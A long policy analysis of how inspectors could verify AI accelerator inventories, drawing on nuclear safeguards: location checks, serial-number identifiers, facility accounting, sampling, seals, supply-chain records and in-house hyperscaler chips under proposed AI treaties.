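A feasible location check is not necessarily secure, and key extraction remains the best technical argument against relying on location checks alone. But an imperfect check can still be useful. Lui's alleged scheme needed false papers and a freight company. With a location check, it would also have needed a way to extract keys from thousands of chips or an explanation for thousands that never responded to the check.

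Customers may also fear that a company that receives data from its chips could control them remotely. Chinese authorities have raised the possibility of backdoors and remote shutdown switches in Nvidia's chips, which the company denies, according to Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location*. Nvidia replies that customers install the Fleet Intelligence program themselves and that it can read data but can't change how a GPU works. The company has published the program's code so that customers can check this. The reply is reasonable for honest customers, but a smuggler can choose not to install the program.

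Privacy is a stronger objection to Fleet Intelligence than to location checks in general. The program reports power use and how busy the GPUs are. This data could reveal a good deal about a neocloud's business to Nvidia, which has its own cloud service. A location check shows only that a particular chip is within a certain distance of a server, much as the radio tags for missiles would have shown only which side of the Urals a missile was on. Regulators could require the location check and leave the other reporting optional.

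Industry groups also worry that tracking will reduce exports, and Shepardson and colleagues expect new compliance costs for Nvidia. Three security companies, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to an NBC report relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The companies acknowledged that they would profit because they develop the tracking technology. Neither side has shown how large the effect on sales would be.

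Finally, officials cannot tell who is using a chip from its location. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything. To enforce the remote-access rule, officials have to check the data center's customers, and chip identifiers won't help them do that.

### Many owners

Counting the chips at one site can detect theft there, but smugglers usually buy chips and divert them between sites. Suppose a distributor in Singapore buys 10,000 chips and sells 2,000 to each of five companies. An inspector who counts 2,000 chips at one company can confirm that its books are correct, but she learns nothing about the other 8,000. If a second company has resold its chips to a sixth, its books may also be correct, showing 2,000 received, 2,000 sold and none in stock. The inspector then has to follow the chips to the sixth company, which may be in another country and may not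 let her in.

Identifiers let an inspector work from the list of chips instead of the list of owners. If the maker recorded 10,000 numbers and the current owners can show her 9,400 of them, she knows which 600 chips are missing and which company last had them. This requires owners to report resales, as uranium plants would have done under the cylinder scheme. Unlike missile owners, chip owners do not yet have to declare a location for each number, and smugglers among them have moved numbers from one machine to another. A key that stays inside the chip is therefore more useful here than it would be for missiles.

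Identifiers also help after a chip has been smuggled. If investigators find an H200 in a Chinese data center, its presence alone may not prove a crime, because the United States has approved sales of that model to some Chinese companies. By comparing its serial number with the maker's records, they would learn whether it came from a licensed sale or from an order for Malaysia, and which distributor to question.

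## A data center's accelerators counted as one account

Smuggled chips are hard to follow because they pass from owner to owner, but a large data center usually has one operator. Its accelerators stay for years, and everything that arrives or leaves goes through a few doors. An inspector can therefore treat the whole site as one accounting area, as the IAEA does with a power reactor, and check whether the number of accelerators inside matches the records.

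### What the proposals ask for

Baker (2023) described an early scheme of this kind in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Countries would declare where their most advanced AI chips are, and would keep them only in factories, data centers, storage sites and destruction plants, or briefly in transit. Inspectors would ask to see chips picked at random from a site's list. They would also look for chips missing from the list, compare the building with its plans to find hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could empty a room before they searched it. Cameras would monitor the site between visits. Baker wanted to show that inspectors could do the counting with methods that had already worked for nuclear material and missiles, but did not recommend the scheme as policy.

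Scher and Thiergart (2024) of MIRI proposed a similar combination of a register, random checks and cameras in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought countries that let foreign inspectors in could introduce it almost at once, but expected secure location checks by the chips themselves to take at least two years. They preferred tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to train one model across many sites.

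MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would cover any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, each country would have to place all such clusters in declared facilities and send an international technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Verification on site would be continuous and could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

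In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded that countries could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Companies would first have to install verification hardware in data centers, and the countries would need a shared data center that both sides trusted. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centers would need checking too.

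Krawec (2026) notes in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the many commentators who reject the comparison with the IAEA usually cite general differences in the technology, in enforcement or in the role of governments. She compared 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions one at a time. The tool closest to a facility account is the itemized list of material that a nuclear site sends to the IAEA, and a data center could submit a confidential list of its hardware in the same way. Krawec considered this idea sound but rated its feasibility low, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. National governments have that power, so the obstacle is smaller for a domestic scheme such as the one Malaysia has announced.

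Baker pointed out other weaknesses in the analogy. Uranium enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can detect, and AI chips leave nothing comparable. Nuclear inspectors also haven't had to work out what a computer was doing. These differences matter little for counting objects in a building, but a great deal for finding secret sites or checking how an operator is using its chips.

### A goal quantity for computing power

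Before she can plan a count, the inspector has to decide how many missing accelerators would be serious. The draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Suppose that each accelerator can perform 10^15 operations a second, and that a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed. For 1,000 accelerators:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

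A goal quantity of 1,000 accelerators therefore looks reasonable. Most of the numbers in this example, including this one, are assumptions meant only to show how an account would work.

For plutonium, the relevant quantity is mass alone, so a thief who has 4 kg instead of 8 kg can't make up for it by waiting twice as long. For accelerators, it is their number multiplied by the time the thief has them, so he can make up for having half as many by keeping them twice as long.

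| Accelerators missing | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 320 | 3 months |
| 80 | 1 year |
| 16 | 5 years |

A goal quantity of 1,000 is therefore meaningful only if the inspector checks about once a month. If she checks once a year, a thief who took 80 accelerators just after one visit could finish the forbidden run before the next. With the 90-day updates in the draft treaty, the thief would need 320 accelerators.

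The answer also depends on technical assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years rather than five, because they assume 50 percent utilization and less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs faster. On their assumptions, 1,000 accelerators would need 12 days.

The goal quantity for accelerators, unlike the IAEA's for plutonium, also has to fall as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, an agreement would have to lower the goal quantity from 1,000 accelerators to about 330 after one year and 110 after two, even if chips got no faster.

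A regulator who worried only about the largest training runs could set the goal much higher. Baker assumed that a serious violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. At the speeds in the example, 10,000 accelerators would perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations in a year, more than a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty. The goal therefore depends on a policy decision about which training runs are dangerous, and people disagree about that much more than about how much plutonium a bomb requires.

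### Closing the balance

Suppose that an inspector's last count found 100,000 accelerators at the site. A year later the operator's books show the following.

| Entry | Accelerators | Who else has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Last count | 100,000 | The inspector |
| New deliveries | + 12,000 | The company that assembled the servers |
| Returned from repair | + 2,600 | The repair company |
| Sent for repair | − 3,000 | The repair company |
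| Scrapped | − 300 | The company that destroyed them |
| Book inventory | 111,300 | |
| New count | 111,180 | |
| Unaccounted for | 120 | |

The operator does most of the counting and the inspector verifies a sample, as at a nuclear site. Software can list every accelerator that responds over the network. Technicians then have to look for the rest, including those that are switched off, broken or still in their boxes.

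Accelerators are items, so the gap should be zero. But the data center's books record 17,900 movements in and out (the reactor's recorded 70), and the gap of 120 is less than 1 percent of that total, so clerical errors are a likely explanation.

The inspector still has to check. She might find 48 accelerators on a workbench, where technicians left them after removing them from servers, and another 40 in boxes on the loading dock, back from repair. These would raise the count to 111,268. A repair company's receipts might show that 24 more left the site without anyone recording the shipment, which would lower the book inventory to 111,276. Eight accelerators, as many as a typical server holds, would still be missing. They would need about ten years to perform 10^24 operations, so she can keep the case open without raising an alarm.

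The entries that balance matter as much as the gap. The site sent out 3,000 accelerators for repair and got 2,600 back, so 400 are still off site. The only record of another 300 is an entry for scrap. An operator who wanted to remove working accelerators could record them as sent for repair or scrapped, just as the operator of a reprocessing plant could overstate the plutonium in its waste. Together with the original gap, these entries come to 820 accelerators, not far below the goal quantity of 1,000.

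The draft treaty would treat a broken or surplus chip as a working one until the technical body had certified its destruction, much as New START counted an empty missile canister as a missile. Under this rule the 300 scrapped accelerators would stay in the account until an inspector had seen them destroyed. The draft would also forbid salvaging parts without permission. Baker suggested a compulsory period of storage before destruction, so that the chips would be obsolete or unusable by the time anybody could divert them.

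### Testing the repair figures

Public failure data can show whether 3,000 repairs a year is believable for about 100,000 accelerators. Most of the data comes from training runs, where companies record how often faults interrupt the work but rarely publish how many chips they removed.

Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one about every 30 minutes, or 17,000 a year. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a lower rate, 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about 10,500 a year for 100,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused about 32 percent of the interruptions in that job, which would be 3,300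 a year for 100,000 GPUs.

Many of those GPUs would never leave their servers. *Leto* (2026) explains that some memory errors stop a program but leave the chip fit for use. In a group of training jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, restarting on the same hardware resolved 23 percent of failures. In a study of 256 GPUs, restarting the training processes could resolve 73 percent. At those rates, between 900 and 2,600 of the 3,300 GPU faults would need more than a restart.

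IBM's experience suggests a higher number. Its hardware failed at a rate of 2 to 5 percent a month, and many of the failures required repair by the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If these are percentages of servers, and each failure involves one accelerator, a site with 12,500 servers would have 3,000 to 7,500 such failures a year.

Failure rates also vary with the age of a cluster and the type of chip. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) reports that the daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent as engineers dealt with recurring faults. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s.

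The 3,000 repairs are therefore believable, but 1,500 or 6,000 would be too. An operator could declare 1,000 working accelerators, a full goal quantity, as broken, and the inspector couldn't detect this from the published rates. Better data from similar sites would narrow the range, but she mainly needs the repair company's records of what it received and sent back. She can also test a few of the accelerators waiting on the dock to see whether they are broken.

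The repair company can send back a different accelerator of the same model without changing the account's total. A register of serial numbers would need two corrections each time.

### Checking the count by sample

The inspector doesn't have to look at every accelerator. If 1,000 of 100,000 are missing, a random check of 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap, as in the example of the empty boxes. But it would be convenient to check whole racks instead. At 72 to a rack, 100,000 accelerators fill 1,389 racks, and a thief would have to empty 14 of them to get 1,000. The inspector would then need to check 268 racks for the same 95 percent chance, according to the formula for sampling fuel assemblies.

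If the thief took whole racks, the inspector would count 1,375 instead of 1,389 and would not need a sample to detect the theft. He would therefore empty the racks and leave them in place. An empty rack with its door closed can look much like a full one, especially if its fans and lights are still running, so she has to open the racks in her sample.

Even that may not be enough, because the thief could take half the accelerators from each of 28 racks, or one from each of 1,000, and a glance through the door might not reveal either. The inspector can avoid the problem by sampling individual positions, such as rack 412, position 31, instead of whole racks. If she draws 300 positions at random from the operator's plan, they will be spread over about 270 racks, so she opens about as many doors as before. The 95 percent chance of detection now holds however the thief has distributed the gaps,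 provided that she can tell a real accelerator from a dummy.

The servers in the Super Micro case show why an inspector has to test for dummies. She could disconnect a rack from the rest of the network, so that no other machine can share the work, and time it on a calculation. A rack with half its accelerators missing would take about twice as long as it should.

A monthly check for 1,000 missing accelerators takes about as much work as a yearly check for 80. The monthly plan requires 12 samples of 300 accelerators, or 3,600 a year, compared with a single sample of 3,676 for the yearly plan. Both are meant to detect a thief who wants to perform 10^24 operations, but the monthly checks can catch him while he is still training the model.

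The checks disrupt the operator's work. In a cost estimate for a worldwide scheme, Baker assumed that examining one chip would put 100 chips out of use for a day. On that assumption, with monthly samples, this site would lose 360,000 accelerator-days a year, or about 1 percent of its capacity, which is a lot of money for a large operator. If the inspector needed each rack for only an hour, the loss would be less than 0.03 percent. The loss depends mostly on how quickly she can check a position, so it would be worth designing racks for quick inspection.

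The number of inspectors needed would be manageable if there were few sites. Baker cited estimates that the world has between 100 and 1,000 large data centers. Monthly visits to 100 sites would take 1,200 inspections a year, but visits to 1,000 would take 12,000, four times as many as the IAEA does now.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest comparing a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should need. This check is better at detecting thousands of extra accelerators than a loss. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so the absence of 1,000 would lower the total by only 1 percent, which ordinary changes in workload could easily hide. They add that the comparison is difficult at sites that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and other computers.

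### Receipts and the factories behind them

The count shows whether the operator still has the accelerators he recorded, but he could also cheat by leaving some out of the records. Suppose 13,000 new accelerators arrived during the year, but he recorded only 12,000 and put the other 1,000 in a building next door. The books would balance, and the inspector could open every rack at the declared site without finding anything wrong.

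To detect this, she needs delivery records from someone other than the operator. A *foundry* manufactures the processor chips, a packager joins each chip to stacks of fast memory from another supplier, and an assembler mounts the finished accelerators in servers. Each company's shipments should match the next one's receipts, as with uranium cylinders moving between plants. If the assembler's records show 13,000 accelerators shipped to the site, the operator's figure of 12,000 is wrong.

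An assembler might help the operator to cheat, so the inspector should also check records from further back in the supply chain. For example, the foundry might have shipped 12,900 working processors for this customer. The packager reports that it spoiled 500 and passed on 12,400 finished accelerators. The assembler reports that it rejected 300, kept 100 as spares and delivered 12,000. These figures agree, and to hide another 1,000 accelerators the operator would need false records from all three companies. Memory orders provide a separate check. If each accelerator uses six memory stacks, 12,400 accelerators need 74,400 stacks, and a much larger order would need an explanation.

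The rejects are the weak point in this example because, if nobody examines them, the companies could report working accelerators as failures and then sell or hide them. The packager and the assembler together report 800 spoiled or rejected units, which is close to the goal quantity. Inspectors would have to examine the rejects or watch their destruction, as they would with scrap from the data center.

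The draft treaty would place every stage of production under monitoring, from making processors and memory through testing, packaging and assembly. Any plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. Scher and colleagues consider this practical because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies supply most of the memory. They acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain.

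Factory records cannot be used to check accelerators delivered before monitoring began. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that millions of relevant chips already existed, and they knew of no central record of them. The opening balance of 100,000 accelerators therefore depends on the first count alone. If the operator had moved 5,000 to another building the week before that count, the account would never include them. The gate monitors at Votkinsk likewise could not count missiles that had left the plant before monitoring began.

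These records matter even more if a hyperscaler designs its own accelerators, because there is no independent seller whose invoices the inspector can compare with the hyperscaler's books.

### Seals and cameras where repairs never stop

A reactor core can stay sealed for 18 months, but technicians at a large data center have to open racks every day. At the rate in the 32,000-GPU job, where hardware caused 78 percent of the interruptions, the example site would have about 22 hardware failures a day. If technicians opened one rack for each failure, they would open every rack about once every two months on average. An inspector who sealed all the racks with metal caps would have to replace about 22 caps a day, and by the end of the year she could learn very little from the broken ones.

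Electronic seals suit this work better because the inspector can compare their records of openings with the operator's repair tickets. If a seal recorded an opening at 3 a.m. on Sunday and there is no ticket for it, she knows which rack to check first. But a single data center would need 1,389 seals. That is about 6 percent of the number installed at nuclear facilities worldwide, which Scher and colleagues put at more than 23,000, citing the IAEA.

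It would be cheaper to seal only what people rarely open, such as emergency exits, stores of spare accelerators and halls that the operator has shut down. New racks could also be shipped from the assembler under seal, and the inspector would not need to open them before technicians did.

Elsewhere the site would have to rely on cameras. Unlike the cameras above a fuel pool, these would need to record continuously, because a technician can carry an accelerator out in a box in a few minutes. Filming thousands of servers would produce far more video than anyone could review, and some of it might reveal how the operator builds its systems.

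The doors are easier to watch. In the example, 3,300 accelerators left the site lawfully in a year, about nine a day. A guard employed by the inspectors, or a scanner with a camera, could check each one against that day's paperwork. Anything else large enough to contain accelerators would also have to be opened or scanned. American monitors used this method at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart expect that data centers' existing fences and cameras would probably be sufficient if both sides could monitor them. Watching the doors also keeps the inspectors out of the server halls most of the time, which many operators would prefer.

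Inspectors need to count the accelerators even when the exits are watched, because somebody may bribe a guard or a camera may fail. If the exit cameras stop for a weekend, the inspector can't know what left and has to draw a new sample of 300 positions. This is still much easier than verifying a loaded storage cask again, because she can reach an accelerator at any time.

The draft treaty would let military and intelligence data centers, which are more sensitive than other sites, rely more on automatic equipment and admit fewer foreign inspectors. Baker noted that countries had accepted video cameras and inspectors close to secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions, so secrecy has not always prevented inspection. But those countries knew what a nuclear weapon could do, and many governments are less convinced about the dangers of AI.

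### Sites outside the account

A data center's account, like a reactor's, doesn't cover undeclared sites, even nearby ones. Iraq ran a secret weapons program in buildings next to its declared sites. Baker found no case in which a country had tried to divert a goal quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. Countries that cheated relied mostly on secret facilities. Accounting at declared facilities may have driven them there. If so, good accounts at declared data centers would also push cheating to secret sites.

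Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. By the power estimate above, a site with 1,000 accelerators would need only about 1.3 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centers worldwide, about 500 of them with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a 1.3-megawatt site would not stand out. The goal quantity in the example is therefore about the size at which a secret site becomes hard to find.

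Baker proposes blocking the supply of chips to secret sites. A chip at a secret site must have come from a secret factory or left a declared place, and inspectors can watch factories and declared places. This argument is sound for new chips but does not cover existing chips that nobody declared at the start.

Moving accelerators between declared sites is a smaller problem. A company that had lost 1,000 accelerators could hide the loss by trucking 14 racks from one data center to another between two inspections, so that the inspector counted them twice. Monitoring the doors of the second data center would reveal the arrival. The draft treaty's requirement of 14 days' notice before any transfer would also expose the move, if someone checked for unannounced arrivals.

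### Misuse without removal

An operator can also break the rules without moving any accelerators. At the speeds in the example, 1,000 stolen accelerators need 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, but the site's own 100,000 need only seven hours. The operator could do the forbidden run overnight with every accelerator in place and every seal intact.

Reactors present a similar problem. The operator can place undeclared uranium near the declared fuel, where neutrons turn some of it into plutonium. All the declared assemblies are still there with the right numbers, so the fuel account balances. Inspectors therefore also check the reactor's design and operating records and keep the core under seal or camera surveillance. They may also detect the plutonium's removal, because somebody has to take the radioactive material containing it out of the reactor and process it chemically, perhaps past a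 camera or a radiation monitor. Inspectors at a data center would lack this advantage, because the product of a forbidden training run is a file that the operator can copy over a network or use in the same building.

To detect misuse, inspectors would have to account for the computing itself. Baker and four co-authors describe the idea in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Inspectors estimate the site's total computing, for example from the hours its chips were active, and compare it with the work the operator has declared. Ideally the declared work adds up to 100 percent of the total.

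This account is much harder to close than a count of accelerators, because computing has to be measured like a bulk material. The 100,000 accelerators provide 36.5 million accelerator-days a year, and the forbidden run needs only about 29,000 of them, or 0.08 percent. If inspectors could measure the site's total computing with a standard deviation of 1 percent, the figure the IAEA expects for a plutonium reprocessing plant, that standard deviation would equal more than 12 forbidden runs. The operator would have to hide about 40 runs in the year for inspectors to have the same 95 percent chance of detection as in the plutonium example, with the same 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

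An error of 1 percent may also be optimistic. A study Baker co-authored finds no simple way to work out from outside how fast a chip is computing. One reason is that training often repeats some calculations to save memory, so two runs that do the same useful work can keep the chips busy for different lengths of time.

Inspectors could instead rerun some of the declared work at their own facility and see whether the results match. Article VII of the version of the MIRI treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow this. Scher and Thiergart consider such reruns difficult, because the operator would have to give secret code and data to a data center that both sides trust.

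Another approach is to make the site unsuitable for forbidden work. The 2015 agreement with Iran required it to rebuild one reactor so that the fuel it produced would be less useful for weapons, and the IAEA was to verify the change. Scher and Thiergart suggest something similar for data centers, in which technicians would divide the accelerators into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but many groups together could not efficiently train a large model. Inspectors would have to check the cables as well as the accelerators, and a new training method that needed less communication could make the limit useless.

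If inspectors have no reliable way to check what the accelerators compute, the draft treaty would require the operator to switch them off. A facility account would then be close to sufficient, because the inspector would only have to establish that the accelerators are still there. The power meter should read almost zero, and the racks can stay sealed for months because nobody repairs accelerators that are switched off.

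## Identifiers for accelerators that are never sold

An inspector has no customer invoices to check for accelerators that a hyperscaler designs for its own use. The company orders the chips from a manufacturer, installs them in its own buildings and runs them until they are obsolete, so few outsiders have any record of where they are. But the chips could lawfully be in only a few places, so an inspector may not need to identify each one, as long as they stay with the company that designed them.

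### How many there are

The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. The technology site tbreak reported the figures as 3.8 million TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs. These may not be counts of physical chips, because Epoch AI usually converts each type of chip into the number of H100s with the same computing power, and an inspector can't compare a converted figure with a physical count.

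| Company | Accelerator | Published figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, all versions | 3.8 million | Outside estimate, possibly in H100 equivalents |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | About 1.4 million | Outside estimate that uses Amazon's disclosures |
| Microsoft | Maia 300 | Possibly over 1 million in 2027 | Company plan |

The Amazon figure was about 2.5 million until March 2026, when Epoch AI replaced its inferences from one large project with volumes Amazon had disclosed. The correction of 1.1 million chips is 1,100 times the goal quantity of 1,000 accelerators in the data center example, so an outside estimate can't replace an account.

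Microsoft will put 96 of its own AI chips in each rack, so a million would fill about 10,400 racks and draw roughly 1.7 gigawatts, according to Nellis and Cherney in *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips*. An earlier report put the order under discussion at more than 300,000 chips for 2027, but a Microsoft manager said such figures did not reflect the program's scale, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip*.

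These fleets are growing fast. The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two* gives a projection of 4.3 million TPU shipments in 2026 and 10 million in 2027.

### The case for a facility account alone

If one company takes delivery of every chip of a certain type, an inspector can treat the whole company as one accounting area, as START I did with a country's mobile missiles:

accelerators that should exist = accelerators delivered − accelerators destroyed

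If the factories have delivered a million Maia chips and inspectors have watched 30,000 being destroyed, Microsoft's sites, repair shops and warehouses should together hold the other 970,000. No distributor or broker has handled the chips, so nobody has to trace them from buyer to buyer.

If a company never sells an accelerator, finding one outside the places it ships to is evidence of diversion. Nvidia sells the H100, so one in a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur may be there lawfully, and a customs officer needs its serial number to find out. If Microsoft has shipped its Maia chips only to its own sites and repair companies, an officer who finds one in that warehouse needs only to recognize the model.

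In-house chips are also less attractive to thieves, because most AI developers write their programs for Nvidia's chips and moving a program to another chip can take months. In 2025 Anthropic assigned dozens of developers to get more than a million Trainium chips working, with help from Amazon's engineers. Another software company gave up despite Amazon's help, according to iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*. This protection is weakening, because Amazon and Google have released tools that let developers run programs written in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, on their chips with little rewriting. It also never offered much protection against the company itself, which already knows how to use its own chips.

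### Are they really never sold?

Google's TPUs no longer fit this description. Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reported in July that they were starting to become a commercial hardware business. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has signed a limited number of contracts for complete TPU systems. It booked the first revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the rest in 2027, according to Hardwareluxx's *Amazon plant Verkauf von KI-Chips*.

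In November, senior Google executive Vahdat (2026) listed customers' own data centers among the places where TPUs now run, in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. He counted nearly 100 TPU customers, including trading firms, retailers and universities, though many presumably rent the chips in Google's cloud. Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs in its cloud, starting in 2027 (Oracle, 2026).

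| Accelerator | In other companies' data centers, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google's TPU | Yes, and at Oracle from 2027 |
| Amazon's Trainium | Tests only, with sales planned for late 2027 |
| Microsoft's Maia | No sales announced |

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company intends to sell Trainium but gave no prices, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports that Amazon is already testing the chips in data centers it does not run and will sell complete systems rather than individual chips. Microsoft has reportedly discussed supplying Maia chips to Anthropic but has not reached a deal.

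In some cases outsiders can't tell where the chips are. Meta now runs some of its AI services on TPUs, but Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* says, despite its headline, that their location is unclear. Epoch AI assigned every TPU to Google in its ownership estimates, but said it would revisit this because Broadcom, which works with Google on the chips, planned to sell them to other companies, including Anthropic.

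The company that owns an accelerator may also not be the one that uses it or the one that owns the building. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Oracle leases data centers, so its landlords may control the doors an inspector wants to watch.

From 2027, a TPU in an Oracle data center will therefore not be suspicious. An inspector can still use accounting by giving each buyer its own accounting area and matching Google's shipments with the buyer's receipts, as the IAEA does for uranium. This is manageable with a few large buyers that take whole systems, but becomes harder if buyers start to resell. An officer who found a TPU abroad would then need an identifying number or key to learn which buyer had lost it.

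The chips would need that identity from the start, because nobody knows at the factory which ones the designer will sell. Jassy said that Amazon would probably decide every year how many Trainium chips to sell and how many to keep for its own cloud. If only chips made for sale received an identity, those that Amazon first used itself and sold later would lack one.

### Retired accelerators

Jassy also said that a chip works in Amazon's cloud for five or six years. A site that holds 100,000 accelerators and replaces them steadily would therefore retire 17,000 to 20,000 a year. The data center in the earlier example scrapped only 300, because most of its accelerators were still new. At 20,000 a year, losing one in 20 retired accelerators would reach the goal quantity of 1,000.

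Little public information exists about what hyperscalers do with their own accelerators after retiring them. Cloud companies resell some ordinary used servers and parts. If they also sold old accelerators, a market would appear for chips that supposedly have none. A customer that had bought TPU or Trainium systems could also create a market by reselling them.

Retired chips remain worth controlling. They are as fast as when new, and the goal quantity falls as software improves, so 1,000 old accelerators could be more useful to a violator in 2032 than in 2027. An inspector has to follow retired chips to a shredder and count them there. Identifiers help because an operator could otherwise send 1,000 broken or worthless chips for destruction and record them as 1,000 working ones.

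### Borrowing 1,000 accelerators

A company that never sells its chips can still move them between its own sites, and a facility account at each site may not reveal the move. Suppose sites A and B should each hold 100,000 accelerators, but the company has moved 1,000 from B to a secret building. The inspector counts A on Monday and finds all 100,000. On Tuesday night the company trucks 1,000 accelerators from A to B, so the inspector finds 100,000 at B on Thursday. Both accounts balance, but the two sites together hold only 199,000.

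Now suppose that the company has given her a list of the identifiers at each site. At B she picks 300 accelerators at random and reads their identifiers. One accelerator in 100 belongs to A, so the chance that she finds at least one of them is

1 − 0.99^300 = 0.95

The company can't hide the shortage by recording the transfer. If it reports that 1,000 accelerators moved from A to B, B's book inventory rises to 101,000 and the shortage reappears.

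She needs the whole list for this. If she knows only the 300 identifiers she read at A, about three of those accelerators will be among the 1,000 on the trucks, and her sample at B has only about a 1 percent chance of including one of the three.

Spreading the loss over many sites doesn't help the company either. If ten sites are each missing 100 accelerators and each borrows 100 for the inspection, a sample of 300 at each site has a 26 percent chance of finding a borrowed accelerator at any one site, but a 95 percent chance of finding one at one or more of the ten sites.

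The identifiers must also be hard to copy. The 1,000 accelerators in the secret building leave 1,000 unused numbers on B's list. If the numbers are on stickers, staff can print new stickers with the unused numbers and put them on the borrowed accelerators, and every number the inspector reads will match the list. The 95 percent figure still holds if nobody can copy or move the tags.

### Three ways to do without identifiers

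An inspector can also prevent double counting by controlling the movement of accelerators or the timing of inspections. The costs depend on the number of sites. For example, a company might have 40 sites with 100,000 accelerators each, for a total of 4 million, about the reported size of Google's TPU fleet.

| Method | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous counts | 40 teams on the same day | Accelerators on the road that day |
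| Freeze on movements | No transfers until the last site is finished | Someone has to enforce it |
| Monitored gates | Guards or scanners at every site all year | One unwatched door |
| Identifiers | 300 readings at each site, and the full list | Copied numbers |

**Simultaneous counts** at one company's 40 sites would take 200 inspectors in teams of five. That is possible, though expensive to repeat every month. DeLand and colleagues consider such counts impractical when the controlled objects are numerous and widely dispersed. The company would need some notice, and it could use that time to move accelerators unless a freeze began with the announcement.

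**A freeze** needs fewer people. Four teams that each finished one site per working day could cover all 40 in two weeks. But if nothing could enter a site during that time, about 18,000 new accelerators would wait in warehouses, assuming each of the 40 sites receives 12,000 a year. The Next Web values 400,000 TPUs intended for Anthropic at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 each. At that price, the delayed accelerators would be worth about $460 million. The inspectors could instead ban only transfers between sites and allow deliveries from the assembler, but then somebody at each gate would have to tell the two apart.

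Monitored gates would reveal the trucks on Tuesday night whether or not an inspection was under way, and they also detect theft. Staffing one guard post around the clock all year takes about five people, so 40 sites with one post each would need about 200. Cameras and scanners could reduce that number.

Identifiers add the least work to each inspection, because the inspector already has to open about 300 positions at each site to look for gaps and dummies, and can read a number at each one. Most of the work comes earlier, in producing a list that she can trust and a tag that the company can't copy. Gates have the advantage of needing no cooperation from the chip's designer, which here is the company under inspection.

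### What the operators already have

Hyperscalers have to keep track of thousands of servers to repair them, so they already use several kinds of identifier. The simplest is an asset label, usually a barcode on a server or rack that matches an entry in the company's database. The Super Micro case showed that labels are easy to move.

Software can also read serial numbers from the hardware. Amazon's driver for Trainium, for example, reports one for each chip. But the company under inspection wrote the software for its in-house accelerator, whereas a dishonest operator of Nvidia GPUs would have to tamper with another company's software to falsify the number.

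Keys inside security chips are much harder to copy. Google's Titan is a small chip that checks a machine's basic software at startup and can prove the machine's identity with a key. Google has described Titan as part of its servers and peripheral devices, which doesn't establish that each TPU has its own key. Amazon's Nitro system includes a security chip on the server's main board. Both are better evidence about the server than about the accelerators inside it, because the server's key stays behind if technicians move the accelerators to another server.

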